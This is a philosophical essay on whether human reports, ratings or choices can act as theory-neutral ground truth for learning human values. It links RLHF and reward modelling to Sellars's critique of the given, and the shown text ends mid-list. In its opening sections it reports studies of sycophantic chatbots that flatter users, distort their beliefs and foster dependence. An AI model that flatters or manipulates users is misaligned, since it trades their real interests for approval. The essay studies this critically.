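# Is there a theory-neutral ground truth for learning human values?

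## Ground truth, value learning and three kinds of human signal

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer from evidence what people value, instead of having programmers write it down in advance. People provide this evidence when they describe how they feel, grade the system's answers or pick one option over another. Engineers often treat one of these records as ground truth, the data that count as correct when they score the system's estimates. The question of whether a human record can serve as ground truth before anyone has interpreted it is a new form of an old philosophical dispute over what Wilfrid Sellars, in the 1950s, called "the given".

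Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and it tells her that she was right. She enjoys the answer, gives it a thumbs-up and comes back most evenings. Two months later, she tells a friend that the conversations did her no good. A company that wants its chatbot to serve her values has to decide whether to rely on her enjoyment, her thumbs-up, her return visits or her regret.

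Researchers have observed the parts of this story separately. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) split 1,364 Americans into groups, most of which discussed personal problems for three weeks with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Users of the affirming AI felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. Over the same weeks, they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral AI were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend measurably less time with others. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial of chatbots tuned to seek or avoid a personal relationship with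 the user. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Sadness at parting from the AI still rose, and the month brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

Thumbs-up data give some support to treating the regret as the truth and the rest as illusion, but regret can be mistaken too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined users' ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations liable to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions drew a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell well below average where users had already acted on the AI's words and regretted it ("it wasn't me", some wrote), but stayed above average where users had taken on false beliefs, apparently without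 noticing. The ratings therefore reflected what users had noticed by the time they gave them, and a later judgment has the same weakness. The woman may have turned against the chatbot because her friend disapproves of it. Some people also continue to value the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes users who describe validation from ChatGPT as healing, as well as others who blame it for isolating people from their friends.

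### What a biopsy does for a scan

*Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) traces the term "ground truth" to remote sensing, where it has been used since the 1960s. Someone can check whether a satellite image shows wheat by visiting the field.

In medicine, a biopsy can serve as ground truth. A radiologist sees a shadow on a scan, a surgeon takes a piece of the tissue, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. To test an AI scan reader, researchers count how often it agrees with the pathologist. This works well because the tissue is there whatever the scan shows, and the pathologist examines it without relying on the scan, so the scan's errors do not carry over. Two radiologists who disagree about the shadow will also read the pathologist's finding in the same way. The pathologist relies on plenty of theory about stains, cells and what a tumour looks like, but that theory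 is not the one in dispute. A biopsy is therefore *neutral between rivals* but not *theory-neutral*, if theory-neutral means having evidential force with no prior assumptions about what the evidence means.

A gold standard is a proxy that people accept as good enough to serve as ground truth for a limited purpose. Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues (2014), in *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?*, describe it as the best test available under reasonable conditions, which may still be imperfect. One of their examples concerns the seam in the roof of the mouth, which closes as a person matures. Researchers sorted 140 scans of it into five stages and used the result as ground truth. Three experienced orthodontists then sorted 30 of the images again and agreed closely. Cardoso and colleagues still don't call the result a gold standard, because nobody had compared the stages with actual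 tissue. People looking at the same scans can agree closely even if the scans don't show the bone accurately.

Cardoso and colleagues reserve "ground truth" for reference values that nobody has checked or can check, while *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists*, a glossary, treats it as a stand-in for a gold standard that would cost too much to establish. In both usages, the term describes the role people give to data, and data can have that role without being correct. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that if an AI scores 94 per cent against doctors' labels, the score measures how often it agrees with the labels, not how often it matches clinical reality.

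Moods, attitudes and values cannot be checked against a tissue sample. *People make mistakes* (2024), a paper on annotating subjective states, concedes that researchers cannot measure such states directly and must judge their ground truth by how much they trust the annotators.

### How AI systems learn from people

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward. In a board game the rules supply the number. For a chatbot somebody has to supply it, and the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages:

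1. People look at pairs of answers and mark the better one.
2. Engineers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those marks.
3. They train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly on the reward model.

The second stage needs a formula that connects scores to marks. Nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which *RENEW* (2026) gives in its standard form. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

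P(A marked better than B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives 95. Training adjusts the scores until the observed marks are as probable as possible. The reward model then stands in for the people and can score millions of answers that no person has read. Developers now also train on synthetic data written to fit a specification or "constitution" for the model, but according to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback still plays a central role.

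In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an engineer records what a person does and looks for a reward that would explain it. Standard versions assume that the person pursues that reward rationally. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) identifies this assumption and drops it. How much the assumption matters depends on the aim. A robot arm that only has to copy a skilled worker can copy the worker's mistakes too and do no worse than the worker. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, sets the higher goal of learning a function that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable system can make the world better for them than they could themselves. Such a system has to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

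### Reports, ratings and choices

These methods draw on three kinds of signal, a signal being any recorded human output that somebody uses as evidence of values.

| Signal | The physical record | The usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Report of experience | Words, or a position on a scale, in answer to a question about how the person feels or felt | What the experience was like for that person, and so whether it was good for them |
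| Rating | A mark attached to an item: a thumbs-up, a number of stars, the better of two answers | How good the item is by the rater's standards |
| Choice | An action, with the options open at the time: a purchase, a return visit, a closed window | Which option the person values more |

A report is about the person, a rating is about a thing, and a choice, which need not be about anything, is an action whose result the person lives with. By that test the comparisons in RLHF are ratings, although papers often call them choices, because an annotator who marks answer A as better does not have to take A's advice. Some well-known results are borderline. In another of their experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots and asked which one they would most want to keep talking to. The flattering one was picked by 54.6 per cent. These people tended to say that it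 understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a flattering AI rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. That is a forecast of a choice, and people can be wrong about what they will do.

The woman's evening produced less evidence than it seemed to, once we sort it into the three kinds of signal. Her enjoyment becomes a signal only when somebody asks about it and she answers. The thumbs-up is a rating, the return visits are choices, and the regret is a report she made two months later to a different listener.

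The middle column of the table lists slider positions, button presses and timestamps, while values appear only in the right-hand column. Someone has to interpret the recorded data to infer values from them. The debate about ground truth for values is about whether any signal can reveal values without such interpretation.

### Four demands in one phrase

People who ask for ground truth may be asking for any of four things:

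- **Existence:** there is a fact for the data to be right or wrong about.
- **Access:** the data track that fact.
- **Neutrality:** reading the data takes no prior theory of what they mean.
- **Authority:** when the data conflict with something else, the data win.

A good biopsy comes close enough to all four that nobody needs to separate them. Elsewhere they come apart.

Endometriosis is a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows in other parts of the body. Doctors long treated surgery, with a laboratory check of the removed tissue, as the gold standard for diagnosis. *The problem with the 'truth'* (Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why recent guidelines no longer do. Surgeons can miss lesions that are transparent, buried under scar tissue or inside the muscle of an organ. Scans miss most superficial lesions, and routine laboratory work can miss the smallest.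 A lesion can therefore exist even when every available test fails to find it.

Högberg and colleagues use Mars as an example of access to the world without theory-neutrality. Investigators trained a classifier to sort images of the surface into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74 per cent accuracy. They then regrouped the same pixels into five broader classes, and a new classifier reached 92 per cent. The images represented the surface equally well both times, but the number of classes depended on which kinds of terrain someone planning a rover landing would need to tell apart, which the images alone can't determine.

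People can treat a label as the correct answer even when they have no way to know whether it is. A much-used dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous based on a field guide. Its compiler put the species of unknown edibility in with the poisonous ones, and the record of which they were is gone. For decades programmers have marked a classifier wrong whenever it disagreed with those labels, including where nobody knew the answer. People can even treat a label as correct when no single correct answer exists. When crowd workers disagree about whether a sentence is positive or negative, projects commonly take the majority vote as the correct answer, even if the sentence could fairly be read either way.

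Neutral data about a person are easy to get if they don't also need to have authority on what she values or what is good for her. A server logs that the woman pressed thumbs-up at 21:04. Every rival account of her values can accept that entry, but as a record of a button press it has no authority on whether the chatbot was good for her. It might have some authority as a record of what she values, but reading it that way requires a theory, such as that she was judging the advice and not the warmth, or that she would press the same button tomorrow.

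For human values, neutrality is the demand to examine most closely, because two of the others depend on it. If a thumbs-up counts as evidence only under some theory of why people press the button, then it gives access to the woman's values only as far as the theory is sound. It also can't decisively refute that theory, because without the theory it isn't evidence about values at all. The alignment researcher Abram Demski goes further and rejects even a gold standard here. Existence depends less on neutrality. The woman may have definite values that no record shows without interpretation, much as a patient may have lesions that no test finds.

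### Who makes the assumption, and why

Few engineers say outright that they believe in a neutral signal of human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for what the field takes for granted. They started with four influential papers on training language models and other systems from human preferences, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt substantively with value alignment. Two team members read each of these papers and answered a list of 13 questions about it.

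They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by "values". Eighty-two per cent used preferences to stand in for values, and 9 per cent started from principles. Ninety per cent treated values as measurable, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation (choosing whatever scores highest on a single numerical scale). Ninety-one per cent named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

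The readers agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined value, so the 79 per cent figure is rough; they agreed on preferences in more than 85 per cent of cases. All four starting papers belong to the RLHF tradition, so a tilt towards preferences is unsurprising, and the sample stops in 2024. Treating preferences as a stand-in for values is also a weaker claim than treating a recorded preference as a neutral reading of them, and some of the papers disclaim the stronger one. The OpenAI team behind one of the four wrote that its procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values". The survey does establish that an argument is missing, because a paper that doesn't define values gives no basis for inferring them from recorded preferences.

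Ghasemi and Crowley put the assumption into symbols in order to attack it. RLHF, they write, depends on feedback that behaves like random noise around a ground truth. They write the feedback from evaluator *m* as

r_m = R* + b_m + ε,

where R* is the true reward, b_m a systematic bias and ε random noise. The usual assumption sets b_m to zero. Raters may then be careless and inconsistent, as they often are, and more data will still cure it, because random errors cancel in the average. Bias does not cancel. Suppose a blunt answer is worth 5 to the user and a flattering one 2, and that flattery adds 4 to whatever mark people give. The averages settle at 5 and 6, and every further rating makes the wrong ranking more certain. Ghasemi and Crowley prove the general version: a learner that comes to do nearly as well as possible by the observed feedback, where that feedback favours the wrong action,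 goes on losing a fixed amount of true reward at every step.

Their remedy is to check raters occasionally against "axioms", such as safety constraints or facts of logic, and to trust raters less if they fail. This works in their model under several conditions, one of which is that the axioms agree with the true reward on average. That condition is reasonable for a robot that must not hit a wall, but it is hard to think of an axiom the company could use to judge whether the woman's evenings were well spent. Even these critics still assume a hidden R* and an unbiased signal of it, though they get that signal from the axioms instead of the crowd.

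Technical papers from September 2026 still set up the problem this way. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) assumes a ground-truth reward function, which it calls unobservable, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats preference labels as noisy measurements of a "gold reward".

Engineers have good reasons to posit a ground truth. Training reduces a measured error, and measuring error requires a target. In a simulation, the researcher writes the true reward, generates artificial preferences from it and checks whether the method recovers it. This is a fair test of the method because the true reward exists by construction. The better textbook accounts also state the limits of applying this approach to real people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the Bradley–Terry model "does not claim that human values are literally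 scalar or logistic", and recommends reading it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward model approximates people's preferences, not the true reward, which nobody observes, and that pooling many raters does not produce a neutral "human preference". Högberg and colleagues, who want the field to stop talking about objective truth, grant that fixing a ground truth is a necessary and pragmatic step.

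So training needs a target, and somebody has to pick one. A company that trains on the woman's thumbs-up will get a different chatbot from a company that surveys her two months later and trains on her answer. The measured error will fall for both companies, but neither will learn from that which of them picked the right record.

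## Can any evidence be simply given?

Suppose somebody asks the company why it trusts the thumbs-up. An engineer might answer that people who press the button usually tell interviewers that the chatbot helped them. That answer depends on a belief about what interviews show, so the next question is why the engineer trusts the interviews. Every further answer will raise the same question. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about whether this series of reasons can end in something that supports other beliefs and needs no support itself.

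### The regress of reasons

Someone who expects Fred to die soon because he has an untreatable cancer loses our agreement once it turns out that the cancer is only a hunch. A palm reader who expects the same thing because Fred's lifeline is short does no better. The line really is short, but the palm reader has no reason to think that palm lines have anything to do with length of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* uses these cases to introduce the *Principle of Inferential Justification*. To have justification for believing P on the basis of evidence E, a person needs:

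1. justification for believing E, and
2. justification for believing that E makes P probable.

The hunch about cancer fails condition 1, and the palm reading fails condition 2. Condition 2 requires justification for believing that E and P are connected, so a real connection isn't enough. Hemlock kills people, but someone who merely guesses that it does has no justification for expecting Fred to die after drinking it.

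The company easily meets condition 1, because its server logged the woman's thumbs-up. But it needs condition 2 to infer anything about her values from that button press.

The regress argument needs only condition 1, which appears here as the second of five premises:

1. A person has justification for a belief either through inference from other beliefs or without inference.
2. Inference gives justification only if the person already has justification for the beliefs it starts from.
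3. A chain of inferences that comes back to its own conclusion gives none.
4. No finite mind can complete an infinite chain of inferences.
5. People can have justification for at least some beliefs.

It follows that some beliefs can be justified without inference, and that any other justified belief must ultimately rest on such beliefs. Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but without it the argument shows only what justification would have to be like if there were any, and a radical sceptic can accept that.

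Condition 2 multiplies the regresses. If E is a person's evidence for P, she also needs some F as evidence that E makes P probable, then some G as evidence that F supports that claim, and each of these starts its own chain. Many philosophers, including some foundationalists, therefore reject condition 2. They say it confuses having justification with being able to show that one has it, which people need only when challenged. Its defenders reply that nobody has challenged the guesser in the hemlock example, yet the guesser still seems to lack justification. Much of the later dispute about the given depends on whether this condition holds.

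*Foundationalists* accept the conclusion of the regress argument. They hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that all others rest on them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle reached this view because he found the alternatives, circular reasoning and an endless series of reasons, equally implausible.

*Coherentists* hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together as a system, rather than by a chain of support, so no belief has to come first. Critics ask what ties such a system to the world. *Infinitists* such as Peter Klein accept the endless series of reasons. Klein argues that a person only needs to have a further reason available at each step, not to run through them all. People arguably already hold infinitely many justified beliefs, such as that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 1, and so on.

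The philosopher James Pryor thinks examples make a better case for foundational beliefs than the regress argument does. A person who believes she is tired or has a headache doesn't seem to work this out from anything else. Such examples support the claim that foundational beliefs exist, but they don't show that everything else people know rests on them.

### Sellars's triad

Wilfrid Sellars agreed that people know many things without inferring them, but denied that this gives knowledge a traditional foundation. He argued this in three lectures at the University of London in March 1956. The philosopher Tyler Burge later called the published version "the most influential paper of the period" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Wilfrid Sellars*).

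Sellars begins *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* with the theory of *sense data*, which holds that a person looking at a tomato is directly aware of a bulgy red patch and only indirectly aware of the tomato. The tomato might be wax, but she seems unable to be wrong about the patch, so the patch looks like a good starting point for knowledge.

Sellars found that the theory's defenders wanted to hold three things at once. In slightly simplified wording, these are:

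- **A.** Sensing a red patch entails knowing, without inference, that the patch is red.
- **B.** Nobody has to learn how to sense such patches.
- **C.** People do have to learn how to know that a thing is of a certain kind.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If sensing brings knowledge (A) and a newborn can sense (B), then the newborn knows that something is red before it has learned to classify anything, which contradicts C. The defender has to give up one of the three, and each option has drawbacks.

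Without A, sensing happens to a person but isn't something she knows. It may still be necessary for knowledge, since she couldn't see that the tomato is red without sensations, but it can't be the knowledge on which the rest depends. Without B, sense data lose their connection with the tickles, itches and afterimages that everybody has, although the theorists introduced sense data as the technical counterparts of these. Giving up C contradicts most empiricists' conviction that all classification takes learning and perhaps even the use of symbols.

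Sellars himself gives up A. He keeps sensations as part of the explanation of how people come to see things, but denies that having one is a case of knowing. He calls the sense datum a "mongrel" of the idea that people have sensations without any training and the idea that they have noninferential knowledge that serves as evidence for everything else. A sensation makes no claim, so it can be neither correct nor mistaken. This apparent immunity to error made it tempting to treat sensations as the most secure knowledge of all.

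The triad is a strong argument, but only against someone who holds all three statements and won't drop any of them. Later foundationalists mostly agree with Sellars that sensing is not yet knowing, but they argue that sensing can still justify a belief, which the triad doesn't rule out.

### A necktie under electric light

A sense-datum theorist can fall back on a more modest starting point. Knowing that a thing *is* green may take learning, but "it looks green to me" is such a weak claim that knowing it might not depend on knowing anything else.

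Sellars replies with a story about John, who works in a necktie shop and has only ever looked at things in ordinary light. His neighbours agree with him about the colours of the ties. Then the shop gets electric lighting. John shows his neighbour Jim a tie he calls green, but Jim says it isn't green and takes him outside, where it is blue. John wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties, though that would be a strange change. He protests that they both saw the tie was green in the shop. Jim answers that they can't have seen that, because it wasn't green.

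When a customer next asks about this tie in the shop, John suppresses the urge to say "green" and says "blue". He infers that it is blue from what happened outside, rather than seeing that it is. After some time, he learns to say, "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

Sellars thinks that John has learned to withhold his endorsement of a claim about the tie. He doesn't think John has discovered a safer kind of fact, about how things look to him, that doesn't depend on any facts about ties. An experience of seeing that a tie is green contains the claim that the tie is green, and calling it "seeing" endorses that claim. A person who says "it looks green" reports the same kind of experience without endorsing the claim. Nobody can withhold endorsement of a claim they don't understand, so the concept of looking green presupposes the concept of being green.

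To have the concept of green, John has to know how to tell a thing's colour by looking, including where to look at it from and in what light. According to Sellars, it isn't enough for John to say "green" whenever a green thing is in front of him in good light. He must also know that the light is good. This seems to make learning impossible, because John would have to notice the colours of things to find out which light is good, and would already have to know which light is good to notice their colours. Sellars replies that a child picks up habits of response one at a time, over years, and that these habits don't amount to a concept of any colour until enough of them are in place. A child therefore acquires such concepts together, even though the training is piecemeal.

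Critics object that this argument is about concepts, not justification. Koons (2016), in *A Myth resurgent*, lists William Alston, Daniel Bonevac and Pryor among the philosophers who grant that a person needs the concept of being green before she can think that something looks green. They deny that her justification for thinking so must come from what she knows about green things. Alston also suggests that "looks red" may be a single unit that stands for a quality of experience, rather than "looks" plus the ordinary word "red".

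Koons tries to close this gap with a case about St Elmo's fire, an electrical glow that appears on steeples and aircraft during thunderstorms. Smith, who has read some science, sees the glow and immediately judges it to be St Elmo's fire. Jones, who gets his picture of the world from supermarket tabloids, sees the same glow and immediately judges it to be a ghost. Neither infers anything. Only Smith's belief is justified, and Koons thinks this is because the theory that supplies Smith's concept is a good one. Jones can weaken his claim to "I am having a ghostly experience", but that gives him no reason to believe in a ghost. How things look supports conclusions about how they are only if the concepts used belong to a justified theory.

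Gregory Dawes objects that words like "red" and "round" differ from "ghost" because they belong to a common-sense picture of the world that hardly varies between cultures. In reply, Koons borrows a thought experiment from Paul Churchland about aliens whose eyes detect heat. Hot things look to them the way white things look to us, and cold things the way black things look to us. It would be absurd to translate their word for hot things as "white", because nearly everything they said would then be false. The word gets its meaning from its place among their other beliefs, not from the sensation. Koons concludes that "red" also relies on a theory, but one so well supported that nobody notices it.

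This argument leaves something for the foundationalist. Koons concedes that Jones may be fully justified in a belief about his own experience, but denies that this belief can support a belief about anything else. A foundationalist who accepts condition 2 of the Principle of Inferential Justification never thought it could do so alone. But foundations matter only if they can support other beliefs. The company, too, wants the woman's signals for what they reveal about something else.

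### What gives a report its authority

Sellars then turns to the given in general, which he describes in section 32 of the essay as a level of fact with two features. First, people know these facts without inference and without presupposing any other knowledge. Second, this knowledge is the final court of appeal for every other claim about the world. He warns against treating the two conditions in the first feature as the same. Most philosophers assumed that knowledge which presupposes other knowledge must be inferred from it, and Sellars considers that assumption part of what he called the Myth of the Given.

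Sellars accepts that noninferential reports can express knowledge. When John says "this is green" in daylight, he can know that it is green without having inferred it. McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, stresses that Sellars's target is traditional empiricism, which holds that experience gives knowledge that presupposes no other empirical knowledge. An empiricist who drops this claim of independence can agree with Sellars.

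Sellars asks where the authority of "this is green" comes from. He starts with a simple answer, which he calls the "thermometer view". On this view, the report expresses knowledge because John reliably says "green" when he looks at green things in standard conditions, much as the mercury in a thermometer reliably rises with the temperature. Sellars accepts the view in part. He agrees that the report's authority consists in its reliability, because anyone who hears John say "green" can infer that something green is there.

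But a thermometer is reliable in that way too, and it has no knowledge. Sellars argues that for a report to express the speaker's own knowledge, the speaker must recognise the report's authority. John has to know that when he says "this is green" in good light, something green is usually there. That is a general fact of the form "X is a reliable symptom of Y". So John can't know even one particular fact by observation unless he also knows some general facts. Traditional empiricists had held instead that particular observations come first and generalisations are built from them.

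This looks like a new regress. To know that his reports are reliable, John would seem to need earlier observations. Those would count as knowledge only if he already knew then that his reports were reliable, which would take still earlier observations, and so on. Sellars replies in section 37 that John must *now* be able to cite past cases as evidence, but needn't have known at the time that they were cases of anything. As a small child, he said "green" in front of green things out of mere habit. Later, when he has the concepts, he can remember those occasions and count them as evidence that he is reliable.

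The reply answers a regress in time but leaves a circle in the order of support, because John's trust in his reports still rests on particular cases, and his knowledge of those cases still rests on that trust. Sellars accepts this. He writes that other empirical beliefs rest on observation reports in one "logical dimension", and that observation reports rest on other beliefs in another. He rejects the picture of knowledge as an elephant standing on a tortoise, because nothing supports the tortoise, and the picture of it as a serpent with its tail in its mouth, because it has nowhere to begin. He thinks empirical knowledge is rational because it is a self-correcting enterprise that "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once".

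The requirement that a speaker know her own reliability is the most contested step in the essay. Alston (1983) defends *immediate* knowledge, which doesn't depend for its status on other knowledge, and objects that a creature too unsophisticated to give reasons could still know things by perception. A toddler who sees that the dog is in the kitchen seems to know it, yet has no views about its own reliability. Sellars can answer that to call a state knowledge is to place it "in the logical space of reasons", among things that a person can justify, and that the toddler can't yet justify what it says. That position is consistent, but it comes close to denying by definition that the toddler knows anything. The toddler's case counts against Sellars's account of what it takes to know something, but less against his account of what it takes to *use* a report as evidence, because a parent who relies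 on the toddler's word still needs some reason to think that toddlers are right about dogs.

### The Sellarsian dilemma and its critics

Laurence BonJour later condensed Sellars's argument into a dilemma. Foundationalists say that a basic belief is justified by some direct awareness, such as an experience of pain. Either this awareness has propositional content, meaning that it represents something as being so, or it doesn't. If it does, it could be right or wrong, and it needs justification itself. If it doesn't, it needs no justification, but it also seems unable to give any, because it doesn't support or count against any particular belief. The regress continues in both cases.

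Hasan (2013) states explicitly in *Internalist Foundationalism and the Sellarsian Dilemma* that the dilemma has force against *internalists*, who hold that a person has justification for a belief only if she is aware of, or has access to, some reason to think it true. Philosophers have attacked both alternatives of the dilemma and the internalist requirement.

Donald Davidson gave the classic defence of the claim that states without propositional content can't justify anything. He argued that a sensation can cause a belief, but that causing a belief doesn't justify it, and that a sensation can't stand in a logical relation to a belief because it can't be a premise. Hasan replies that something can support a belief without being a premise. Pryor, Richard Fumerton and BonJour, who later became a foundationalist, point out that a belief can fit an experience or fail to fit it, as the belief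 that one has a headache fits the headache. Paul Moser adds that a proposition can explain why an experience is as it is.

So Davidson's argument fails as it stands. The replies show that a relation of the right kind can exist, but not that its existence alone justifies a belief. Suppose a person's visual field contains a red pentagon among dozens of other coloured shapes. If she believes that there is one, her belief fits her experience, but it could still be a lucky guess. Internalists hold that she must also be aware of the fit for her belief to be justified.

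Fumerton's theory relies on *acquaintance*, a direct awareness that involves no judgment and no use of concepts. On his view, a person has noninferential justification for believing that she is in pain when she is simultaneously acquainted with the pain, the thought that she is in pain, and the correspondence between the two. These acts of acquaintance need no justification because they aren't judgments. They can still bear on what she believes because the thought has propositional content.

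BonJour's version differs in requiring the person to judge, or be in a position to judge, that her belief fits her experience. Hasan objects that this judgment can be right or wrong like any other and needs justification too. If justifying it requires a further judgment of fit, the regress returns. If it can be justified without one, then so could the original belief, and BonJour had no reason to require a judgment of fit.

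Hasan concludes that Fumerton's theory escapes the dilemma and that BonJour's doesn't. But Fumerton's theory depends on a kind of awareness that many philosophers can't find when they look for it. They know what it is like to be aware of a pain, but not what it is like to be directly aware of the correspondence between a pain and a thought. Hasan answers that verifying that one has this awareness is harder than having it, because verification takes a further layer of acquaintance. That explains why people might miss the awareness, but doesn't give a doubter much reason to believe it exists.

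The theory also allows very few foundational beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most such theorists don't count beliefs about the past as foundational, and a present experience soon becomes a past one. Timothy McGrew makes his foundations infallible by having the person refer to her experience only as "this". But it is hard to infer from "I am experiencing *this*" what kind of experience it is. And even if the woman in the chatbot case is acquainted with her own enjoyment, the company isn't, because it has only her words or clicks.

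**Seemings.** Michael Huemer argues against the claim that every state with propositional content needs justification. On his view, called *phenomenal conservatism*, if it seems to a person that P, that gives her some justification for believing P, as long as she has no reason to doubt it. A seeming has content, because it represents P as true, but it isn't a belief. People who learn about the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, stop believing that the lines differ, but one line still looks longer to them. It makes no sense to call someone irrational because a line looks longer to her or, for the same reason, to ask her to justify how it looks.

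Pryor's view of perception is close to this. He holds that justification can be *immediate*, meaning that it doesn't come from other beliefs, and still be open to defeat by later evidence. Older foundationalists tended to confuse being immediate with being immune to defeat. A shopper who sees a red table doesn't first need a reason to trust her eyes, as long as she has no reason to distrust them. This answers a common argument against foundations, that because any report might turn out wrong, every report needs support in advance.

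Both views have the drawback of making justification very easy to get. Stewart Cohen imagines a shopper who wants a red table and worries about buying a white one under red lights. She looks at a table and it seems red, so on either view she has justification for believing that it is red. If it is red, it isn't a white table under red lights. She can therefore conclude, just from the look of the table, that the lighting isn't deceiving her, even though a white table under red lights would have looked the same. John made much the same mistake when he insisted that they had both seen a green tie.

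Seemings can also come from bad sources. In Susanna Siegel's example, Jill fears that Jack is angry with her, and her fear makes his face look angry to her. It is hard to accept that an experience produced by fear can justify her belief that he is angry, and philosophers who do accept it usually add that something else is wrong with her thinking. Hasan makes the related point that once a person notices that P seems true to her, several hypotheses could explain why it does, and P is false on some of them. She then needs a reason to prefer the hypothesis on which P is true. Moretti, in *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness*, likewise argues that people can easily lose the justification their seemings provide by reflecting on them and speculating about what caused them. If so, seemings can justify beliefs in everyday life, where people rarely reflect on them, but not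 when somebody examines them as evidence.

**Reliabilism.** Alvin Goldman rejects the internalist condition. On his reliabilist theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, unless the person has some reason to distrust it. If the process starts from something other than beliefs, such as light reaching the eye, the resulting belief is foundational. The person doesn't have to know that the process is reliable, or even that it exists. This is the thermometer view without the second of Sellars's requirements. On this view, the toddler knows about the dog, and the regress stops at any reliable process that takes no beliefs as input.

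BonJour's counterexample is Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance and doesn't know it. One day, he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. He has no evidence for or against this, and no view about where the belief came from. Most people feel that the belief is unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it. Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, who has a chip in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, seems no more justified than Norman. In the opposite counterexample, a demon systematically deceives someone who has exactly our experiences. That person's processes are unreliable, but he still seems as reasonable as we are.

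Reliabilists have amended the theory to deal with these cases, with mixed success, and they can also challenge their critics. Michael Bergmann argues that if Norman needs some awareness of why his belief is likely to be true, he will need justification for that awareness too, which restarts the regress. BonJour's original demand was so strong that it would have ruled out coherentism as well, because a person would first need justification for thinking that her beliefs cohere and that coherent beliefs tend to be true.

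Reliabilism therefore offers the strongest case that a belief can be justified without resting on anything the believer knows. But it doesn't restore the given as Sellars defined it. The given had to be the final court of appeal, something a person could cite when others disagreed. Norman can't cite his clairvoyance, because he doesn't know about it. If he learned about it and wanted to rely on it, he would need other knowledge to find out whether it worked.

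How a person checks that her senses are reliable matters. Reliabilism seems to allow her to establish that her colour vision is reliable by noting, again and again, that a thing looks red and that it *is* red, even when her only evidence that it is red is that it looks red. She would get a perfect score however bad her eyes were. Some philosophers think such an argument can be legitimate for someone who has no doubts to begin with, though all agree that it is useless against anyone who does.

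### Theory in the eye

Philosophers of science reached a conclusion that sounds like Sellars's by a different route. They argued that what people observe, or report that they observe, depends in part on the theories they hold, which is called the *theory-ladenness* of observation. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who thinks the sun goes round the earth, sees the sun moving up from the horizon. Kepler, who thinks the earth turns, sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), wrote that the chemist Antoine Lavoisier saw oxygen where Joseph Priestley had seen air without phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning things gave off.

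Jerry Fodor replied in a 1984 paper, *Observation Reconsidered*, that illusions persist even when people know about them. People who have measured the Müller-Lyer lines and know why they look unequal still see one as longer. If beliefs could freely shape perception, knowing that the lines are equal should make them look equal. Fodor concluded that much of perception works independently of what people believe, and that scientists with rival theories can therefore see the same things.

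Fodor's argument, if it is right, limits how far theories can change what people see, but it doesn't affect Sellars's argument. Theory-ladenness concerns what causes an observation and which concepts people use to describe it, while the given concerns what *supports* a belief. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal whatever theory of optics the observer holds, but they are the same length. To know when to trust how lines look, the observer has to know something about the conditions in which lines look as long as they are, just as John had to know about electric light. Conversely, a pathologist's training may shape what she sees under the microscope so thoroughly that she sees a tumour at once, without inference, and a reliabilist can count her belief as foundational despite the theory in her training.

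Fodor's illusions therefore support the idea that people who disagree can start from some of the same observations, as two radiologists who read a scan differently could with the biopsy. But they don't show that any observation is theory-neutral, because people who agree about how the lines look can still disagree about what that is evidence of.

### The triad restated for values

Sellars's triad was about patches of colour. The following version, about values, is the present author's own adaptation:

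- **A.** A signal is, by itself, evidence that the person who produced it values something.
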